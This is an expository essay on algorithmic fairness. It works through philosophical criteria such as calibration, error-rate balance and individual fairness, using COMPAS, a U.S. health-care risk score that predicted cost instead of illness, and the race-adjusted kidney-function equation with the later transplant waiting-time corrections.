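Hedden argues that an organiser could attach prizes and penalties to the predictions and still not treat anyone differently because of their room. This answers the possible objection that predicting a coin toss can't be unfair because nothing depends on it. The example also works with borrowers instead of coins. Suppose a program's scores match borrowers' real chances of default, and the borrowers are randomly assigned to two rooms. The error rates may again differ between the rooms. Past injustice may have affected who has a good credit record, but the program does not wrong anyone because of their room.

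Hedden is more cautious about calibration. The coin example doesn't rule it out, but one example doesn't prove that fairness requires it, so Hedden adds a separate argument. If a score of 0.6 meant a different chance of the outcome in each group, an official would have to read the same score differently depending on a person's group, and that looks like treating people differently because of their group. But calibration can conflict with other ideas of fairness. If the coins had no labels and the program's only information was that every coin in room A had a 0.1 chance of heads and every coin in room B a 0.3 chance, it could be calibrated only by using people's rooms to score them. Hedden would then rather give up the rule against using group membership than give up calibration.

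### Predictions from other people's records

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, accept that the coin program is fair, and therefore that the ten criteria are not necessary for every fair prediction. They deny that this tells us much about systems like COMPAS. We can measure a coin's bias by tossing it a thousand times. Developers can't release the same defendant a thousand times to see how often he reoffends, so they look at what happened to other defendants with similar records.

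Viganò and colleagues compare two ways of pricing car insurance. One insurer's model is trained only on the customer's own driving, and another's is trained on many drivers, some of them similar to the customer in age or gender. The second insurer's customer may pay more because of accidents that strangers caused. Viganò and colleagues think this is wrong unless something justifies it, because it treats the customer as a specimen of a type. The usual justification is that better predictions benefit people overall. They suggest that this may be enough only if the harm from mistakes falls proportionately on different groups, and that a criterion such as error-rate balance might make it proportionate. They don't claim to know which criterion would do this, but they argue that the coin thought experiment can't rule one out.

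Their logic is right, since a condition can be unnecessary for predictions in general and still be necessary for one kind. The moral distinction is less secure. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer, whom they cite as an opponent, doubts that there is a clear difference between judging people individually and judging them by statistics. For example, an insurer that raises a premium after two crashes has learned from other drivers that people who crash twice tend to crash again. Viganò and colleagues reply that we can generalise from one person's past alone. That may work for a friend who is always late, but a court has too little history to do it for most defendants.

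Hedden's version with borrowers is also a problem for them. Even if the scores in that version came entirely from other people's records, sending borrowers to rooms at random would wrong nobody because of their room. This suggests that the source of the data is not the important difference between rooms and races. Hedden acknowledges a better candidate, which is that nobody has been oppressed for being in room B and that being there doesn't affect a person's coin.

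Lazar and Stone build on that difference in an argument that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. They call a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it without unreasonably worsening predictions for advantaged groups. The coin program passes this test because nobody could improve its predictions for room B. A lender's model might fail it if the lender never collected records, such as rent payments, that would identify reliable borrowers in a poor neighbourhood.

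### Gaps as evidence

Failing to meet a criterion can be a warning sign of unfairness even when fairness doesn't require meeting it. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) defends using the ratio of false positives to false negatives this way. A court should weigh the two kinds of mistake against each other in the same way for Black and white defendants, and if the ratio differs between the groups, it may not have done so. Babic and Johnson King (2025) also treat such a difference as initial evidence of unfairness, because they take fairness to mean caring equally about each group.

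Hellman doesn't consider unequal ratios of false positives to false negatives unfair in themselves, because they also depend on base rates. The coins show that the ratios can differ even when base rates are equal. Room A has three false positives for every false negative and room B has one, although the program uses the same cutoff in both rooms. Hedden accepts that any of the ten failures might be evidence of unfairness, so he and Hellman disagree less than it might appear.

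The strength of the evidence depends on what else could have caused the gap. In ProPublica's figures for COMPAS, the false positive rate was 1.6 times the false negative rate for Black defendants and about half the false negative rate for white defendants. But ProPublica used the same cutoff for both groups and the scores were roughly calibrated, so the difference in recorded base rates is a more likely cause than a decision to take mistakes about Black defendants less seriously. The gap is still a good reason to check how police and courts produced those base rates.

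### Matched pairs and group averages

Beigang (2023), in *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria*, tries to keep both error-rate balance and equal predictive value by changing who is compared with whom. An auditor would compare pairs of defendants who are alike in every respect except race, rather than all Black defendants with all white defendants. The two criteria conflict when base rates differ between groups, and if the matching works, the matched groups should have similar base rates. Beigang concedes that a raw gap between groups doesn't establish unfairness, but denies that designers must choose between the two criteria.

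In Hedden's example, the method would pair people from different rooms whose coins have the same label. No label appears in both rooms, so there would be no pairs, and the auditor would have no reason to call the program unfair.

Matching real people is harder. Suppose a bank refuses a Black applicant and accepts a white applicant who earns more. An auditor might decide that the two aren't a match because their incomes differ. But if lower income is partly a result of how society treats Black people, matching on income hides some of the unfairness the auditor is looking for. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann go further and argue that such traits partly make up race and sex. They give the example of a hiring program that favours mathematics graduates, in a society that steers men towards mathematics and women away from it. On their view, no two people could differ only in sex, so someone has to decide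 what counts as part of sex before matching people.

Benjamin Eva rejects calibration within groups, the one criterion that Hedden did not reject. In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, Hu (2024) discusses a case in which a program uses credit scores to estimate drivers' risk. Among drivers rated at 5%, the real risk is 3.75% for the young and 2.5% for the old, so the program overstates the older drivers' risk by more. Among those rated at 10%, the error favours the old, and the two errors cancel out. Eva concludes that the program is fair to both age groups even though it isn't calibrated within them.

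*Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition* (Eva, 2024) instead proposes base-rate tracking, which requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates. If a lender scores one group as ten percentage points riskier than another on average, the first group's actual default rate must be ten points higher. The coin program satisfies this criterion too, because the average score is 0.5 in both rooms, so Hedden's example rules out neither calibration nor base-rate tracking. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, proved that base-rate tracking is weaker than calibration but still conflicts with error-rate balance in all but trivial cases. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, found a different weakening of calibration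 that avoids this conflict.

Averages can hide mistakes about individuals. If a lender swaps the scores of a reliable borrower and an unreliable one from the same group, the group's average score stays the same. Eva acknowledges this and would combine base-rate tracking with other criteria. Hu objects that when the program overstates the risk of an older driver with good credit, understating the risk of other older drivers does little for that driver.

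### What a calibrated score tells you about one person

Hu mainly disputes the claim that a calibrated score "means the same thing" whoever receives it. Everyone belongs to many groups, and a score can be calibrated for some of them but not for others. Hu imagines a program that gives a score of 8 to Emily, a 20-year-old white woman. The table shows, for each group she belongs to, how many people with that score have the outcome.

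| People with a score of 8 | Share with the outcome |
|---|---|
| White people | 80% |
| 20-year-olds | 80% |
| Women | 67.5% |
| White women aged 20 | 70% |

The program is calibrated by race, since 80% of Black people with a score of 8 also have the outcome. It is also calibrated by age, but not by sex, because men with a score of 8 have a 92.5% chance of the outcome. To interpret Emily's score of 8, someone has to decide which of her groups is the right one to use. Philosophers of probability call this the reference class problem, and they have no agreed solution. Checking more groups helps, but only a perfect predictor could be calibrated for every possible group, because the people a program is wrong about are themselves a group.

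Something similar happens with COMPAS. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) reports that in Broward County, fewer than 50% of women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men with the same score. The scores were roughly calibrated by race, but a judge who relied on that would have overestimated the risk posed by women. Programmers could account for this gap, and Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women for this reason.

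Hedden's example avoids the problem because every coin is labelled with its true chance, so nobody has to ask which group the coin belongs to, but defendants have no such labels. Hu's argument refutes the idea that calibration by race makes any two people's scores comparable. It is a weaker objection to checking calibration by race out of concern about racial discrimination, and Hu allows that calibration might still be useful for diagnosis.

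### One threshold for everyone

Corbett-Davies and Goel think designers should stop trying to equalise group statistics. They recommend estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible, using sex or race if that helps, and then usually applying the same threshold to everyone.

The threshold for detention comes from weighing harm against benefit, as in Stevenson and Mayson's test. It is the harm of detention divided by the benefit of preventing the crime, so if the benefit is twice the harm, the threshold is 50%. If each group had a different threshold, a court would sometimes detain one person and release another who was more dangerous.

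A single threshold usually produces unequal error rates, because error rates depend on how risk is spread within a group. Suppose a court detains every defendant whose risk of reoffending is at least 50%, and there are two groups of 100 defendants. In the first group, everybody has a 30% risk. In the second, half have a 10% risk and half have a 50% risk. Both groups have a base rate of 30%, so each contains 70 people who won't reoffend. The court detains nobody in the first group, so the false positive rate is zero. It detains 50 people in the second group, 25 of whom would not have reoffended, so the false positive rate is 36%. To equalise the rates, it would have to detain people with a 30% risk or release people with a 50% risk.

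Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Error rates average over everyone on one side of the threshold, whereas discrimination in this sense concerns the people close to it. The problem also affects a common test for bias in lending, which compares how often borrowers from different groups repay. A higher repayment rate in one group would suggest that the lender holds its members to a higher standard. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) presents a method that estimates the thresholds themselves. It applies the method to 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and finds that the simpler kind of test can give misleading results.

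The single-threshold view explains well why the coin program is fair, but it relies heavily on the accuracy of the risk estimates. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe how a bank could abuse a calibrated score. Suppose half the people in a neighbourhood have a 5% risk of default and half have a 35% risk. A bank that ignores income and credit history can give them all a score of 20%. If Black and white residents default at the same rate, that score is calibrated by race. With a threshold of 15%, the bank can refuse everyone, including the half with a 5% risk. If most residents are Black, this is very close to redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to minority areas. Checking for calibration and a uniform threshold would not reveal the abuse, so an auditor would have to notice which facts the bank had left out.

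The same decision may also harm some people more than others. Jail, for example, may do more harm to someone who is already poor. Robert Long argues that where mistakes harm one group more than another, fairness requires different thresholds. Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend starting with a single threshold, but they accept that such differences could justify separate ones, and that a lender might have good reason to consider the long-run distribution of wealth.

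### Treating similar people similarly

Both sides in the COMPAS dispute could say they wanted like cases treated alike. ProPublica compared people who had behaved alike, while Northpointe compared people with similar risk scores. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) tried to turn this principle into a rule that a program could follow.

They were dissatisfied with selection-rate parity because a company can satisfy it in bad faith. A lender could offer loans to the right number of minority applicants but choose the least qualified ones, then point to their defaults as a reason to lend to fewer in future. To prevent this, their rule protects individuals. It starts with a measure of distance, *d*, which is 0 for two people who are alike for the purposes of the decision and close to 1 for two who are very different. The program may decide partly by lottery, so each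 person *x* has some probability *p*(*x*) of getting the loan. For a yes-or-no decision, the rule is that for every pair of people *x* and *y*:

|*p*(*x*) − *p*(*y*)| ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*)

If two applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of a loan can differ by at most ten percentage points. A lender could obey this rule by giving everyone the same chance, so Dwork and colleagues have the lender choose the permitted policy that best suits its aims. A computer can find that policy by linear programming, a standard method for optimising under constraints.

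The difficult part is defining *d*. In an example adapted from *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020), a company has two jobs and three applicants. The first has a bachelor's degree and a year's experience, the second a master's degree and a year's experience, and the third a master's degree and no experience. Someone has to decide whether the first is more similar to the second or to the third, and by how much. A large population has so many pairs of people that even writing down a suitable measure may be "completely infeasible", according to *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018).

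Eva argues that the deeper problem is moral. Dwork and colleagues suggest that machine learning could help construct the similarity measure, for instance by finding which traits predict the outcome. But then a second program decides who is similar, and someone has to check whether it is fair. Equally accurate models may also rely on different traits and so produce different similarity measures. Asking a panel of people to judge similarity would build the panel's prejudices into the measure, an objection Eva takes from Fleisher (2021).

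Fleisher's other objection is harder to answer. Suppose a student from a badly funded school and a student from an expensive one apply to the same university, and the second has slightly better exam results. If the measure adjusts for schooling, the two may be at distance 0, in which case they must have the same chance of a place. If it counts only exam results, the university may prefer the second student. The rule's verdict therefore depends on whether schooling should count, which is the moral question an admissions officer wanted to use the rule to settle.

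Eva thinks groups are easier to compare than individuals because they have base rates, which anyone can count. Comparing groups removes the need to measure how similar two students are, but someone still has to choose which groups matter and which outcome to count. In Eva's view, the choice of groups depends on their social and historical significance.

Dwork and colleagues acknowledged that the measure would be hard to find. Ideally it would capture the truth about who is similar, but in practice they expected it to be society's best current approximation. They expected a regulator or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and wanted it published and open to revision. The rejected student could then at least see whether the university had made any allowance for schooling and, if it hadn't, argue that it should have.

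## The health-care programme that predicted cost instead of illness

Courts have no record of crimes that never led to an arrest, so nobody can measure how far a prediction of rearrest departs from a prediction of crime. Hospitals can better check their labels because they record what each patient's care cost as well as diagnoses and blood tests that show how ill the patient was. In 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues used both kinds of record in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* to examine a risk score that health systems across the United States relied on to decide who should get extra care.

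The extra care came from "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and more primary-care appointments. These programmes are expensive, so health systems use scores to pick the patients. By industry estimates, tools of this type are applied to about 200 million Americans a year. Government Technology identified the one in the study as Impact Pro, a product of UnitedHealth Group, the parent company of Optum.

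Obermeyer and colleagues obtained scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile for its programme and asked doctors to consider enrolling any who scored above the 55th.

The program calculated each patient's score from a year of insurance claims, which included age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and past costs but not race. It was trained to predict the patient's total medical spending in the following year, which the developer used as a proxy for how much care the patient needed.

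### Equal costs and unequal illness

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The scores were close to calibrated for cost, since Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar health-care costs. But at the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. At any given score, they also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia. Based on earlier studies, the gap in blood sugar alone would correspond to a difference of about 30% in the risk of death.

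The scores hid this gap because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Average spending alone would not have revealed the problem, because the average Black patient in the sample cost more than the average white patient ($8,442 against $7,540) but also had far more chronic conditions (1.9 against 1.2).

Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending. Poor patients may struggle to reach a clinic or get time off work, even if they have insurance. Many Black patients distrust the health system, and doctors may treat them differently. In one trial, researchers randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor, and those who saw a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care.

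A more accurate cost forecast would not have helped. Suppose a hospital spends $8,000 a year per chronic condition on white patients and $6,400 on Black patients. If a program forecasts costs perfectly, a white patient with a forecast of $32,000 has four conditions and a Black patient with the same forecast has five. A program that predicts illness perfectly would give the same score to a white patient and a Black patient with four conditions each. The first will cost $32,000 and the second $25,600, so an accountant who used that score to set next year's budget could fairly call it biased.

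ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about COMPAS because they applied different tests to the same label. In the health-care case, the result of a single test, calibration, depends on the label. The score is calibrated for cost but not for illness.

Cost was a poor target even by the programme's own aims, though there were reasons to choose it. Health systems run these programmes partly to save money, and insurance claims record costs well. The Society of Actuaries also used cost to judge the accuracy of ten widely used algorithms. But the score's stated purpose was to find patients with complex health needs. There is also evidence that care management doesn't reduce total spending. It mainly prevents sudden deteriorations, while spending on primary care and help at home goes up.

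### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues first estimated the size of the problem with a simulation. They replaced white patients above the 97th percentile with Black patients below it who had more chronic conditions, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The 46.5% figure is not an estimate of what a better program would achieve, because the simulation used the number of conditions patients turned out to have that year, which no program could know in advance. The simulation also moved only Black patients into the group, although some white patients below the cutoff may have been just as ill.

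A second experiment gives a more realistic estimate. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models that differed only in the label they were trained to predict, then tested each on patients who were not in its training data. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest. "Avoidable costs" are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of avoidable costs | Group's share of active chronic conditions |
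|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected for the programme. It also directed the programme towards more of the patients' illness, though it was worse at finding the most expensive patients.

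The developer then repeated the original analysis on its own national data for almost 3.7 million insured patients. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. Working with the researchers, the developer tried a new label that combined health with cost and left the rest of the model unchanged. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

Optum was more defensive in public. In a statement quoted by Morse in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*, the company welcomed the finding that its model was "highly predictive of cost" but called the researchers' conclusions "misleading". It said health systems were meant to consider many other things, above all the doctor's knowledge of the patient. New York's health and financial regulators told UnitedHealth to show that the algorithm wasn't discriminatory or stop using it.

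Nobody had disputed that the model predicted cost. The point about doctors is a better defence, but Obermeyer and colleagues had already found that doctors at their hospital corrected very little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had enrolled people at random within each band of scores, and 26.9% if it had chosen those with the worst predicted health within each band.

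This is strong evidence that better programming can sometimes produce a better decision. The researchers could measure the error, and a new label removed most of it. The original program did not account for the fact that less money is spent on Black patients than on other patients with the same illnesses. Its developer could correct for this gap without first working out why it exists.

### Later work on cost as a target

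Most of the follow-up research uses a synthetic version of the hospital's data, which Obermeyer and colleagues released to protect patients' privacy. Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, used it to ask how much the choice of target matters when the number of places is fixed. They ranked patients by a weighted average of three predictions:

score = *w*₁ × total costs + *w*₂ × avoidable costs + *w*₃ × chronic conditions

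The predictions are first put on a common scale, and the weights add up to 1. Nearly 5% of patients were selected under some weights but not others. When the researchers instead kept one target and compared models that predicted it almost equally well, the share of patients selected by some models but not others was never much above 2%. Two teams could therefore build equally good models and still select different patients, mainly because they had chosen different targets.

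Watson-Daniels and colleagues also searched for the weights that would select the most Black patients, which turned out to be 95% on chronic conditions and 5% on total costs. Selecting more Black patients doesn't by itself make a target a better measure of need, so a hospital would need an independent reason to adopt those weights. When they selected the top 10% of patients, more than half of the group was the same whatever the weights.

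A hospital that has only cost labels can still improve its risk score by giving the model less information. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, trained two models to predict cost. One used 150 facts about each patient, including past spending, age, sex and race, and the other used only the 128 facts about current health. At every programme size, the smaller model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year, and it enrolled more Black patients.

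Their explanation is the same as for neighbourhoods and arrests. Past spending can improve a forecast of cost while making a forecast of illness worse. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of past spending, because the larger model also used race, which Optum's program had left out.

Hospitals may be able to spot a biased label before they build a program to predict it. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents a method for comparing candidate labels and reports that data from 1,024 patients, about 3% of what was available, were enough to identify the least biased.

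Such checks remain useful because cost is still a common stand-in for health. *Advancing health equity in proactive health management*, a 2026 review, reports that researchers often measure health by spending or use of services. Obermeyer had warned that this would be hard to change. In a 2019 news report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, he blamed the whole health system's approach to the problem, not one company. Reanalyses of a single hospital's data can't show how many health systems have since changed their targets.

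### Illness is not the same as benefit

A care programme is meant to help people, so its algorithm would ideally predict how much each patient stands to gain. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that health systems usually assume the patients with the greatest needs will gain the most. That may often be true, but it isn't always. Suppose the programme would cut the chance of an emergency admission from 40% to 38% for a patient with six chronic conditions, and from 25% to 10% for a patient with three. A score that predicts illness would rank the first patient higher, although the second would benefit much more.

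The count of chronic conditions has the same flaw as cost, but in a milder form. A condition enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it, and Black patients in the sample had fewer outpatient visits than white patients. If doctors missed more illnesses in Black patients, the count still understates their needs.

Even if every diagnosis were correct, the labels could still record something other than what decision makers want to know. Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, calls this target specification bias. Often decision makers want to know something counterfactual, meaning what would happen under conditions that did not occur.

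Tal's main example is a project from the 1990s to decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. Rich Caruana, then a graduate student, trained a program to predict which patients would die. When it compared a patient who died with one who survived, it rated the first as being at higher risk 86% of the time. But another program, trained on the same data, learned to predict a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who had asthma. Doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous, so they often sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment saved many of them. A hospital that followed the program's prediction would have sent patients with asthma home without that treatment.

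The labels were accurate, since the records correctly showed who had died. But the doctors wanted to know who would die if everyone received the same care, and no hospital has records of that. Tal distinguishes this problem, called target specification bias, from the use of cost for illness, where the two are different kinds of thing and a developer can replace one with the other. Actual deaths and deaths under equal care are the same kind of thing, but better record-keeping cannot turn one into the other, and more data from the same hospital would only repeat the pattern.

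Tal recommends learning from the people who build atomic clocks. The official second is defined by an undisturbed caesium atom, which no laboratory can produce. Physicists therefore estimate how far each clock departs from this ideal, for instance by varying the density of the atoms and calculating how the clock would behave at zero density. They then report the remaining uncertainty. Hospitals could similarly estimate how patients would have fared under equal care, but they would first have to specify what "equal" means, and Tal notes that doctors, patients and insurers may disagree about that.

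The care programme could have had the same problem. If nurses had kept enrolled patients well, those patients would have seemed not to need the nurses. Obermeyer and colleagues ran several checks and ruled out a large effect of the programme on their measures of health that year. This makes the labels more trustworthy as measures of illness, but it also means we can learn little from them about who benefited from the programme.

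Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, sort such problems into five sources of error. Each could affect a care programme:

- Outcome measurement error: the label differs systematically from the real target, as cost differs from illness.
- Intervention effects: past decisions changed the outcome, so a patient whom a nurse kept out of hospital looks healthy.
- Selective labels: the records show what happened under one decision only, so nobody sees how an enrolled patient would have fared without the programme.
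- Selection bias: the patients whom doctors enrolled in the past differed from those they didn't, so the records represent some groups poorly.
- Confounding: something outside the data affected both the decision and the outcome. A doctor might enrol patients who live alone, for example, and living alone might also make an emergency more likely.

Replacing cost with chronic conditions addresses only the first of the five problems. The other four arise because doctors' decisions affect, or determine, which outcomes anyone can observe. Researchers often overlook these problems. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments on how people and programs make decisions together, and found that 66 treated the label as identical to the real target and assumed that decisions didn't affect outcomes.

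A hospital with more eligible patients than places could offer some of the places at random, then compare the results for patients who did and did not receive an offer. Randomising the offers would deal with selection bias and confounding. The comparison would show which kinds of patients benefit on average, but not what the programme would do for any one patient.

### How many patients to help

Even a program that predicted benefit perfectly would not determine how many patients a hospital should enrol. The cutoff at the 97th percentile does not correspond to any medical threshold. In the label experiment, the top 3% of patients by predicted chronic conditions had 14.8% of all active chronic conditions, so about 85% belonged to patients below the cutoff. If the number of places is fixed, each patient added under the new label displaces another, who may also be seriously ill. A larger programme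 could take both, but the money would have to come from other care.

*End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) presents a method that handles prediction and allocation together. The method requires a figure for each patient's benefit, which the researchers constructed from chronic conditions and avoidable medical expenses. They set the budget at 30% of what it would cost to give every patient one unit of care. In their formula, a number α controls how much priority the worse-off group receives. With these set, a computer can calculate the best allocation exactly. A larger budget or a different α would produce a different allocation from the same predictions.

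## The kidney equation that adjusted for race

Hospitals can measure how well a patient's kidneys work, although they cannot observe how the patient would have fared under different care. The standard measure of kidney function is the glomerular filtration rate, the amount of fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute. To measure it, staff inject a substance that the kidneys remove and track how fast it disappears. Because this is slow and cumbersome, laboratories usually estimate the rate from creatinine, a waste product that muscles release into the blood. Working kidneys remove creatinine, so a high level suggests poor filtration.

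The equation that American guidelines recommended until 2021 dates from 2009, and *Determination of the best method to estimate glomerular filtration rate* prints it in full. For a man whose creatinine is above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, it comes to:

estimate = 141 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^(−1.209) × 0.993^(age), then × 1.159 if he is Black

The result is in millilitres per minute, scaled to a standard body size.

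The multiplier came from the data used to fit the 2009 equation. Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021), in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, explain that the data covered 8,254 people whose filtration researchers had measured directly, 31.5% of them Black. Among people of the same age and sex with the same creatinine level, measured filtration was about 16% higher in the Black participants. Without an adjustment, the equation would have underestimated Black patients' kidney function. According to Harvard Medical School, the cause of the difference is not well understood, and the evidence doesn't support the popular explanation that Black people have more muscle.

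For a 50-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.69, the equation gives an estimate of 18.0 if he is white and 20.9 if he is Black. In the United States, waiting time for a kidney transplant starts to count when the estimate is 20 or less, or when the patient starts dialysis. The white man's time can start now, but the Black man has to wait until his unadjusted estimate falls to 17.3, because 17.3 × 1.159 is about 20. If his filtration drops by 3 a year, that takes about three months.

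This looks plainly unfair if the two men's kidneys are equally bad. But the multiplier implies that the Black man's kidneys filter more, which direct measurements can test.

### Errors with and without race

In 2020, the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force to reconsider the adjustment. Some hospitals had already deleted the multiplier and given everyone the non-Black estimate. Inker and colleagues instead fitted a new equation to the old data with race left out. They tested both approaches on 4,050 people from other studies. The table shows the median error in each group.

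| Equation | Black participants | Other participants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 equation | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 3.2 |
| 2009 equation, multiplier deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 7.6 |
| 2021 equation, no race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 7.6 |
| 2021 equation with a second blood marker, no race | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high | 3.0 |

(One gap differs slightly from the sum of its errors because of rounding.)

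The task force recommended that every American laboratory adopt the 2021 equation at once. The equation gives the 50-year-old man an estimate of 19.1, whatever his race, so his waiting time can start. But it more than doubles the gap between the groups' errors. Refitting the equation divided the error more evenly than deleting the multiplier did, but did not remove it. Inker and colleagues varied the weight of Black participants in the data from 0 to 100%. This shifted the error from one group to the other without changing the gap, so whoever assembles the data decides which group gets the less accurate estimates.

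The new equation treats the groups more equally on a different test. Doctors often consider an estimate good enough if it is within 30% of the measured rate. The 2009 equation met this standard for 85.1% of Black participants and 89.5% of others, and the 2021 equation for 87.2% and 86.5%. As with COMPAS, which version is more equal depends on the measure, even though this time nobody disputes the target.

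The measurements have weaknesses too. The studies used different methods to measure filtration. When Inker and colleagues corrected for this, the 2009 equation's estimates were no longer too high for Black participants but were too low for everyone else, and the gap between the two groups was unchanged. So it is less certain than news reports suggest that the old equation made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than they were. The test also included only 14 Black participants with a measured rate below 30, far too few to show how accurate any of the equations is near the transplant limit of 20.

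Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021), in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, studied a more relevant group, 1,658 Black adults with chronic kidney disease. The common estimates matched their measured filtration poorly. Without the multiplier, these patients reached the transplant limit sooner. Removing the multiplier lowers every Black patient's estimate, so the second finding follows from the arithmetic and doesn't show that the earlier date was right.

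### One number for several decisions

Doctors use the same estimate to diagnose kidney disease, refer patients to specialists, set drug doses, list people for transplants and decide who may safely donate a kidney. A lower estimate helps a patient in some of these decisions and harms them in others.

James Diao, then a medical student at Harvard, and his colleagues estimated the size of these effects in *Clinical Implications of Removing Race From Estimates of Kidney Function* (2021). They took survey data on more than 9,500 Black adults and recalculated each person's filtration without the multiplier. Harvard Medical School reports their projections for the whole country:

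- Nearly a million more Black adults would have a diagnosis of kidney disease.
- Up to 14,000 more would qualify for a transplant.
- Up to 560,000 would no longer qualify to donate a kidney.
- The number whom guidelines would steer away from certain diabetes drugs, including metformin, would rise by 28%.

These figures describe what would happen if hospitals deleted the multiplier. The 2021 equation changes Black patients' estimates by less, but it also changes everyone else's. Harvard Medical School's *Analysis forecasts effects of new race-free kidney-function testing* reports a later projection by Diao's team that about 222,000 Black adults might need lower doses of some drugs or have to avoid them, while 1.47 million other adults might no longer need such precautions. Physician's Weekly (2022) adds that 3.96 million non-Black adults could newly qualify as kidney donors. If the new equation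 overestimates non-Black adults' filtration, some of them will take doses that their kidneys can't clear or donate a kidney they needed.

So no single adjustment to the estimate helps Black patients in every decision. A designer who lowered the estimate to speed up their transplants would also withhold drugs from some of them. It makes more sense to get the estimate as accurate as possible and then set a separate threshold for each decision, because the harm of a mistake differs between decisions. For example, the transplant limit of 20 could be raised without changing anyone's metformin dose.

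### Giving back waiting time

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the American transplant system, banned race-based estimates in July 2022. The ban didn't restore the waiting time that people had already lost. According to OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*, a second policy, effective January 2023, required hospitals to backdate the waiting time of Black candidates whom the old calculation had disadvantaged. A hospital had to show that a candidate's estimate had been over 20 with race included and would have been 20 or less without it (Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance, 2023). The man with estimates of 20.9 and 18.0 would qualify.

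By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had received extra time. HealthDay (2026) reports on a study of the policy by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues. The median gain was 1.7 years, which is a lot when the average wait is three to five years. The transplant rate among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began, then fell by 0.1 a month. The rate for everyone else did not change significantly. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) adds that 7,484 of those given extra time had a transplant during the study.

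No other group's transplant rate fell, even though moving one person up a queue moves somebody else down. This is probably because the total number of transplants was growing, so the rate for Black candidates could rise without lowering anyone else's. Other patients may still have waited longer than they would have without the policy.

The study compares trends before and after January 2023, so other changes at about that time may have contributed. The same caution applies to the network's own figures in *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report* (Li, 2024). In the two years after the 2022 ban, the share of transplants going to Black patients rose from 28.4% to 30.2%, and deaths among Black candidates on the waiting list fell from 5.1 to 4.3 per 100 patient-years. But deaths fell in every other group as well, and Li warns that the policy may not be the cause.

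Fewer than one in three Black candidates received any extra time. Khazanchi suggests that some were not diagnosed until their kidneys failed, and that some hospitals had fewer staff to search for old test results, which were often in other health systems' files. The policy could make up for a delay only if a laboratory had recorded it, so patients who had not seen a doctor early enough received no extra time, though they may have lost the most years.

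The correction may also have been too generous to some candidates. Hospitals could prove a case with an old laboratory report that listed separate results for Black and non-Black patients. Using the non-Black result is the same as removing the multiplier, and that approach underestimated Black participants' filtration the most in Inker and colleagues' test. A direct measurement would have been better evidence, but few patients would have had one years earlier. With only estimates available, the network gave the benefit of the doubt to the people who had been made to wait.

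### Whether race should be an input

*A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* describes a dispute within the profession over the change. Some members saw it as an unscientific concession to campaigners. Others thought it was unscientific to record race as a yes-or-no answer without regard to ancestry or social circumstances.

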